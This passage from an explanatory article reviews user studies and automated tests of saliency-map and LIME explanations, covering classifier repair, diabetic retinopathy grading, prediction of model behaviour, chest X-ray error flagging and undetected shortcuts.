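No group chose between the classifiers without seeing highlighted words, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. But people without them would have had little besides test accuracy to judge by, and it was higher for the wrong classifier.

In a second experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten posts with ten highlighted words per post, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each person, showed each new version to five more people, and retrained again. A third round, run the same way, produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of a person's time. When submodular pick chose the posts, workers removed about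 200 words, and at least half of the workers had marked 174 of them.

This is good evidence that LIME can help people repair a classifier when the bad features are easy to recognise. "Posting", for example, obviously has nothing to do with religion. In simulations before the experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that users could identify untrustworthy features. The task also gave the workers a hint that real users don't get. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes the set-up as a comparison of two models, only one of which contains a bug.

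### Eye doctors with and without maps

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, had ten eye doctors grade 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease on a five-level scale. The doctors worked with no assistance, with a chart of the model's score for each level ("grades only"), or with both the chart and an integrated gradients heatmap. The correct answers were grades that experts had agreed on.

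| | Unassisted | Grades only | Grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse disease detected | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the grades. If 100 of 1,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, adding the heatmap to the grades would, at these average rates, catch about one more of them and raise about five more false alarms. Given the margins of error, chance could explain both differences.

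The evidence of harm is clearer when doctors' accuracy is measured on the full scale. Doctors who saw grades with heatmaps were more accurate for patients who had the disease (P < 0.001) but less accurate for patients who didn't (P = 0.006). One plausible reason is that heatmaps usually have bright spots even when the retina is healthy, and doctors may mistake them for lesions.

*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) is an earlier analysis that covers nine doctors and gives more detail on the diseased eyes. The doctors chose the correct level for 47.5% of these eyes unassisted, 56.9% with the model's grades, and 61.5% with grades and heatmaps, each give or take about 5.5 points. The model alone was correct for 57.5%. Heatmaps added nothing to the grades in most cases, but they helped when the eye was diseased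 and the model was uncertain, when the photo was poor, and when advanced disease had signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment.

These averages combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so they measure diagnosis more directly than error detection. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes one case in which doctors overruled the model. The eye had moderate disease, but the model gave another level a higher score. Two of three unassisted doctors saw no disease, while all three who saw the model's scores without a heatmap gave the correct grade. Sayres and Krause suggest that the score for "moderate" prompted them to look more carefully.

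*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a later system that shows integrated gradients only for positive predictions, because heatmaps slow graders down. The system groups the highest-scoring pixels and circles each group. Most healthy patients get a negative prediction, so they have no map that could mislead a grader. But the system still draws circles for healthy patients whom the model wrongly flags, and it draws none for patients whose disease the model misses.

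### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands why a model made an error should be able to predict its behaviour on similar inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this with 32 trained undergraduates and two neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tabular records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right on half of the test inputs, so students couldn't do well by assuming the network was always right.

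In the *forward* test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the *counterfactual* test, they saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

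| Data | Accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Income records | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |

LIME clearly helped only with the income records. One likely reason is that every record has the same features, so a weight for education in one record is informative about the next, whereas the words in one sentence rarely appear in another. The interval for film reviews is wide, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit there.

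Some of the explanations were uninformative. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave each of its five words a weight below 0.04, and the surrogate's intercept was 0.91, so the surrogate predicted "positive" even with all five words removed. Replacing three of the words (e.g. "bittersweet" with "teary") changed the network's prediction to "negative", which nobody could have foreseen from the weights. An investigator can recognise such a case without a user study, because the weights are far too small to explain the prediction.

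*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) asked crowd workers to edit hotel reviews to make a detector of fake reviews less confident in its original prediction. When the detector was based on BERT, people did no better with popular explanations of single predictions than with no explanation. They did better when they saw the overall word weights of a linear model trained to imitate the detector, which apply to every review, including new ones.

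Studies of image maps have had similar results. According to *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), Alqaraawi and co-authors found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output for new images. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a large study by Giang Nguyen and co-authors in which attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

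### Maps as error detectors for chest X-rays

Even if people struggle to use maps, a program might be able to use them to flag possible errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then analysed 303,768 decisions per network about whether an image from NIH, Stanford or Hanoi showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were wrong, depending on the network and site.

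The main result is based on Grad-CAM, not on LIME or integrated gradients. Grad-CAM weights each feature map from a late layer of the network by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. For one of the networks, a DenseNet-121, this produces a coarse 10-by-10 grid.

Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to a single number, its *enrichment*, which is the share of the attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.5. They reasoned that a wrong flag might come from something outside the chest, such as a hospital's marker, and that its map would then have a low enrichment.

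They measured how often a correct flag scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column of the table gives the effect of adding enrichment to a detector that already used the network's confidence and whether its predictions agreed for the X-ray and the mirror image of that X-ray. They fitted the detector on NIH data.

| DenseNet-121 flags | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Gain from adding enrichment |
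|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For the second network, a vision transformer, the gains were between 0.000 and 0.005. Allowing for sampling error, Chapagai and colleagues rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

The loss in Hanoi happened because the relationship between map concentration and error reversed. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right. Much of this change probably came from a different mix of findings, because enrichment was close to chance within single findings at both sites.

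The maps failed as a warning because strong evidence for a false finding usually lies in the chest too. A shadow that the network mistakes for a tumour produces a map much like that of a real tumour. For the DenseNet, the full map (before Grad-CAM drops its negative values) also adds up to a fixed multiple of the class score minus a constant. Integrated gradients has a similar property, completeness, so any information beyond the scores at the input and baseline has to come from where the attributions lie, not from their total.

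Chapagai and colleagues didn't test plain integrated gradients, but they ran LIME and a version of SHAP based on expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients, on up to 500 X-rays per site. For the DenseNet, LIME's enrichment score was 0.496 at the NIH, 0.411 at Stanford and 0.600 in Hanoi, so it had the same inconsistency. They didn't add the LIME scores to the confidence-based detector, so the limit of 0.011 applies only to Grad-CAM.

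Maps showed more promise for findings the networks missed. After Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with correct labels from Stanford, adding enrichment improved it by 0.052 for the transformer and 0.030 for the DenseNet. They hadn't planned this analysis, and a hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to use the result. Enrichment is also crude, because a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the right one. A radiologist might notice the difference, but the study didn't include any readers.

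### Shortcuts nobody suspected

In the husky experiment, nearly half of the students, before they saw a map, had suspected that the classifier relied on snow. Finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of is harder, and two studies by Adebayo and co-authors suggest that maps are poor tools for this.

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues first checked the maps themselves. They trained a network on images of birds pasted onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background. Maps from both LIME and integrated gradients highlighted the background. The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels in the training data, because an image's map looked similar whether the network had trained on it with the correct label or the wrong one.

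They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photos, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. With integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 both for a sound model and for one that relied on backgrounds. With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the median was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the flawed one. Most participants noticed that the flawed model's maps highlighted unexpected places, but many still didn't reject it. Participants firmly rejected models with other faults, such as a scrambled final layer, mainly because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong.

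A shortcut is dangerous because it often produces correct predictions, which give people no sign that anything is wrong. Because every participant saw maps, the study can't show what they would have decided from the photos and predictions alone.

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues added that comparison. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median recommendation for a model that relied on a shortcut; lower is better.

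| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made unwarned participants more cautious, but their median of 3 was still far from a rejection. Only participants who were warned and given TCAV rejected the model. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, such as a striped pattern, so it can't find a shortcut that the user hasn't defined as a concept. The study with people didn't include LIME or integrated gradients.

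Adebayo and colleagues included integrated gradients in automatic tests. They trained some networks to rely on a small text tag added to the images of one class, and others to ignore it. They then scored how similar each map of a tagged image was to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and a score close to 0 means they are unrelated.

| Images | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
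|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For the dog photos, the map resembled the ideal one almost as closely when the network didn't rely on the tag as when it did. A reader who saw the tag highlighted in the map could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound network relied on it. Adding the tag to other images and checking whether the predicted label changes is a much better test, and Adebayo and colleagues used it to decide which networks relied on the tag.

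Success at finding a visible, expected flaw doesn't carry over to finding an unknown one, partly because a map can only highlight a shortcut, such as a tag, if the image contains it. If 2% of images have the tag, someone who inspects 20 random images has a 33% chance of seeing at least one. Submodular pick could improve the odds for text, where the same word recurs across posts. For images, it would first need a way to match superpixels between photos, which Ribeiro and colleagues left to future work.

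Whether a map reveals a shortcut also depends on which class's score it explains. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class that the shortcut predicts, but that class is hard to choose without already suspecting the shortcut. Some shortcuts also have no distinct region to highlight. All the attribution methods performed poorly when the planted signal was a blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for. The reader also has to recognise that the model shouldn't rely on the highlighted region. Snow behind a wolf is easy to question, but a bright patch on a knee X-ray could be a sign of disease that the reader doesn't know about.

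### When maps create too much trust

Medical Xpress (2019) reported that in earlier attempts at computer-assisted diagnosis, some screeners relied on the machine too much and repeated its errors. Google's researchers hoped that explanations would help prevent this. However, Chapagai and colleagues cite a later randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

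Their own figures show that a sensible-looking map could easily give false reassurance. At every site, at least 97% of the DenseNet's flags had maps that favoured the chest, but in Hanoi 57% of the flags were wrong. A doctor there who accepted every flag whose map favoured the chest would have accepted nearly all of those errors. Keeping only the half of the flags with the network's highest confidence scores would have lowered the share of errors to 42%.

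People's opinions of explanations are also a poor guide to how useful they are. The students in Hase and Bansal's study rated LIME highest of five methods for film reviews, at 4.8 out of 7, although it barely changed their accuracy on those reviews. Their ratings didn't predict which explanations led to correct answers. Bhusal and colleagues report that 65 participants found maps from their smoothed networks more sufficient and trustworthy, but these ratings measure how convincing the maps are and don't show whether participants could spot more errors with them.

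### Training and better-matched tasks

Defenders of the maps can reply that many studies tested the wrong thing. Elisha and colleagues argue that researchers build and judge most maps as explanations of why the model chose a class, when users often want to know why it chose that class over another. Their tests of such comparisons are fairer to the maps, but they don't involve people, so they can't show that maps better matched to users' questions lead to better decisions.

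Practice may help. In the study by Sayres and colleagues, assistance slowed the doctors at first, but they became faster as the experiment went on, especially with heatmaps. But training alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. Hase and Bansal trained their students and screened out those who misunderstood the explanations, and still found no clear gain on text.

The choice of task can also hide a benefit. Adebayo and colleagues concede that their testers may have relied on the predicted labels because dog breeds are familiar, and that people might use maps more in a field they don't know. Hase and Bansal's students had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, which some found difficult. The counterfactual test is more like investigating one wrong prediction, because students see the explanation beside the edited input. On that test, across both kinds of data, LIME raised accuracy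 by 5.3 points (95% interval −5.3 to +15.8).
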